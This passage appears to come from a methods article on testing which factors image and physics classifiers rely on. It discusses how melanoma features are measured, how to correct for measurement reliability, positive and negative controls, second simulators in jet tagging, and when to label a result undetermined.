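| Asymmetry | number of perpendicular lines (0 to 2) about which the lesion is nearly symmetrical | the same, where "nearly" means an overlap of more than 0.9 with the mirror image |
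| Border | number of eight segments in which the lesion ends abruptly | 4πA/L², from the area A and the border's length L |
| Colour | how many of six named colours appear | how many of six colour ranges contain at least one pixel |

The automatic border measure, 4πA/L², describes a different property from the dermatologists' score. It is highest for a round lesion, whether the edge is sharp or fades into the skin. The finding that all nine melanoma models used the border therefore concerns the shape of the outline. It doesn't show that they used the abruptness of the edge, which a dermatologist would check.

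The colour score is probably also noisy, because a single white pixel from a reflection counts as much as a large white area. This noise makes it harder to detect that a model uses colour. Only three of the nine melanoma models appeared to use it, and Reimers and colleagues suggest that networks may favour shape over colour. But a poor measure of colour would explain the result equally well, and in the experiments with synthetic images, networks usually learned colour more readily than shape.

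Physicists have the same difficulty when they label jets as coming from a quark or a gluon. Vent and colleagues explain that this distinction is well defined only in the simplest approximation of the theory. *Quarks and gluons in the Lund plane* (2021) also describes the task of telling the two apart as intrinsically ill-defined. Vent and colleagues therefore treat their labels as a record of which of two simulated processes produced the jet.

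The same approach works for lesions. Others can check the claim "the output depends on 4πA/L²", whereas "the network uses the border" could be misunderstood. It also helps to repeat the test with every definition an expert would accept, such as overlap thresholds of 0.85 and 0.95 for asymmetry. If the results disagree, the network may use some aspect of asymmetry, but the researcher hasn't identified which.

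### Controls with known answers

Before testing the factors of interest, researchers can test some for which they already know the answer. A positive control is a factor they plant in the training data so that the network is almost certain to use it. A negative control is one the network should have no reason to use.

Planted factors are most informative when added at several strengths, because this shows how strong a signal must be for the method to detect it. Pavlak and colleagues added random noise to skin images and tested whether their screening method could detect it. The method still detected noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, even though a network trained to recognise the altered images had an AUC of only 0.71. At 0.001, the network's AUC was 0.53 and the method found nothing. A negative result from this method therefore doesn't rule out artifacts that faint.

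The main drawback is the extra training, since each planted factor needs its own networks. A positive control also tests the method on those networks, not on the one the researcher wants to check. And planted factors are recorded more accurately than real factors usually are. To imitate real annotations, one could add errors to the record, for example by marking 2% of the altered images as unaltered, and see whether the method still works.

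Negative controls are easy to add, but they should resemble the factors of interest. Reimers and colleagues chose controls that do. A lesion's orientation and its symmetry about a random axis are about as complex as asymmetry and border, and the image number comes from the archive's records, as do age and sex. Such controls can reveal that a test gives too many positive results, as the 2021 results for HSIC showed. They can also provide a baseline for judging the size of an effect, which is useful when even minute effects are significant, as in the cats and dogs experiment by Penzel and Denzler.

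A factor such as orientation can't reveal the false positives that noise causes, because it correlates with nothing the network uses. A second measurement of a factor that the researcher already holds fixed is a better control. If the first measurement were exact, the second would add nothing. In the melanoma example, if each measurement has a reliability L of 0.8, the second border measurement has a partial correlation of √(L/(1 + L)), or 0.67, with the output when the first is held fixed. This is a clear sign that holding the recorded border fixed doesn't hold the real border fixed.

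### Repeated measurement and a range for L

If two measurements of a factor have independent errors and the same reliability L, their correlation is L, so measuring a factor twice also gives the number needed for the correction. It is better to measure separate photographs of the same lesion than to run the same software twice on one photograph, which returns the same value and makes L appear to be 1. HAM10000 has many such repeats, and removing them reduces it from 10,015 images to 7,387. The method takes little work if repeats already exist, but a lot if people have to annotate everything again. It misses any error that the measurements share, such as one caused by a border formula that ignores how abrupt the edge is.

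Averaging several measurements uses them less effectively. The average of k measurements has a reliability of kL/(1 + (k − 1)L). With L = 0.8, averaging two raises the reliability to 0.89 and lowers the false correlation in the melanoma example from 0.32 to 0.24. Averaging ten still leaves a false correlation of 0.12, which is around the threshold of significance for 500 melanomas.

L is often not known exactly, so Westfall and Yarkoni recommend a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the correction for a range of assumed values of L and checks whether the conclusion changes. The table shows this analysis for two invented classifiers. For both, the border and asymmetry have a correlation of 0.6, and the recorded border has a true reliability of 0.8. Each entry is the weight that a regression gives to asymmetry after correction, with all variables scaled to a variance of 1.

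| Assumed reliability of the border | Network that uses only the border | Network that uses both |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | −0.10 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | −0.27 | 0.21 |

If repeated measurements place L between 0.7 and 0.9, the network that uses both factors has a positive weight on asymmetry throughout that range. The other network's weight on asymmetry changes sign within the range, so the data don't show whether that network uses asymmetry.

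Westfall and Yarkoni applied this to people's reports of illegal drug use. The NEO and HEXACO measures of agreeableness seemed to make separate contributions, but only if both scores had a reliability of at least 0.92. Their estimated reliabilities were 0.73 and 0.79, so the claim failed. For neuroticism and the related HEXACO trait of emotionality, the corresponding claim held for any reliability of at least 0.5, which is a much safer assumption.

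Correcting for noise requires more data. In simulations by Westfall and Yarkoni, these sample sizes gave an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, when the factor held fixed was strongly related to both the tested factor and the outcome:

| Real partial correlation | Exact control factor | Reliability 0.8 | Reliability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80 | 180 | 1,200 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 400 | 2,300 |
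| 0.1 | 800 | 1,600 | tens of thousands |

The analysis also assumes that the noise is random and that no used factor is missing. A range for L says nothing about either.

### A second simulator

When a program supplies the factors, a second program takes the place of a second measurement. Replacing Pythia with Herwig changes both the shower and the hadronisation, so a difference in results can't be traced to either one alone. *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026) describes how physicists at ATLAS, one of the experiments at the collider, separate the two effects for background jets. They compare two versions of Herwig that differ only in the shower, and two versions of Sherpa that differ only in the hadronisation.

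Physicists then report the spread in results between shower models as an uncertainty. For part of its data, *Performance and efficiency of a transformer-based quark/gluon jet tagger* (2025) uses the full range of results from three shower models as the shower uncertainty. *Classifying hadronic objects in ATLAS with ML/AI algorithms* (2026) reports that performance can fall by up to 40% when the shower model changes.

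In *Performance versus Resilience in Modern Quark-Gluon Tagging*, Butter, Dillon and colleagues (2022) show that training a network to ignore features that differ between simulators fails when the most useful feature is one of them. They propose training on samples that interpolate between the simulators, so that researchers can tune the mixture on separate calibration data.

Writing a second simulator takes a lot of work, and fields outside physics may have only one. Agreement between two simulators is limited evidence, because both may leave out the same feature of the real world. Even a small test set of real data can reveal the omission.

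### When to leave the question open

Many tests allow only two verdicts on a factor, "used" and "not used". When the factors are only approximately known, there should be a third, "undetermined", and it helps to set the conditions for each verdict before running the test.

- "Used" requires an effect that keeps its sign over the plausible range of L and under every accepted definition of the factor, and that is clearly larger than the effects of the negative controls.
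- "No sizeable use found" requires a margin of error narrow enough to exclude an effect that would matter, and a positive control of that size that the method detected. With 500 images and an observed correlation of zero, the 95% margin is about ±0.09, before any allowance for noise.
- "Undetermined" covers everything else.

These rules would leave many published results undetermined, since few datasets include repeated measurements. They also don't protect against a missing factor, which can make any factor correlated with it appear to have a large, stable effect.

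Researchers can use an undetermined result to decide what to collect next. If the verdict depends on L, a few hundred repeated measurements may be enough to narrow the range. If it depends on the definition, experts have to decide which version they care about. If the main worry is a missing factor, changing the factor in the input is more useful than collecting more observations of the listed factors, which won't help. The change doesn't depend on how accurately the original value was recorded, but the researcher still has to check the edited image for side effects.
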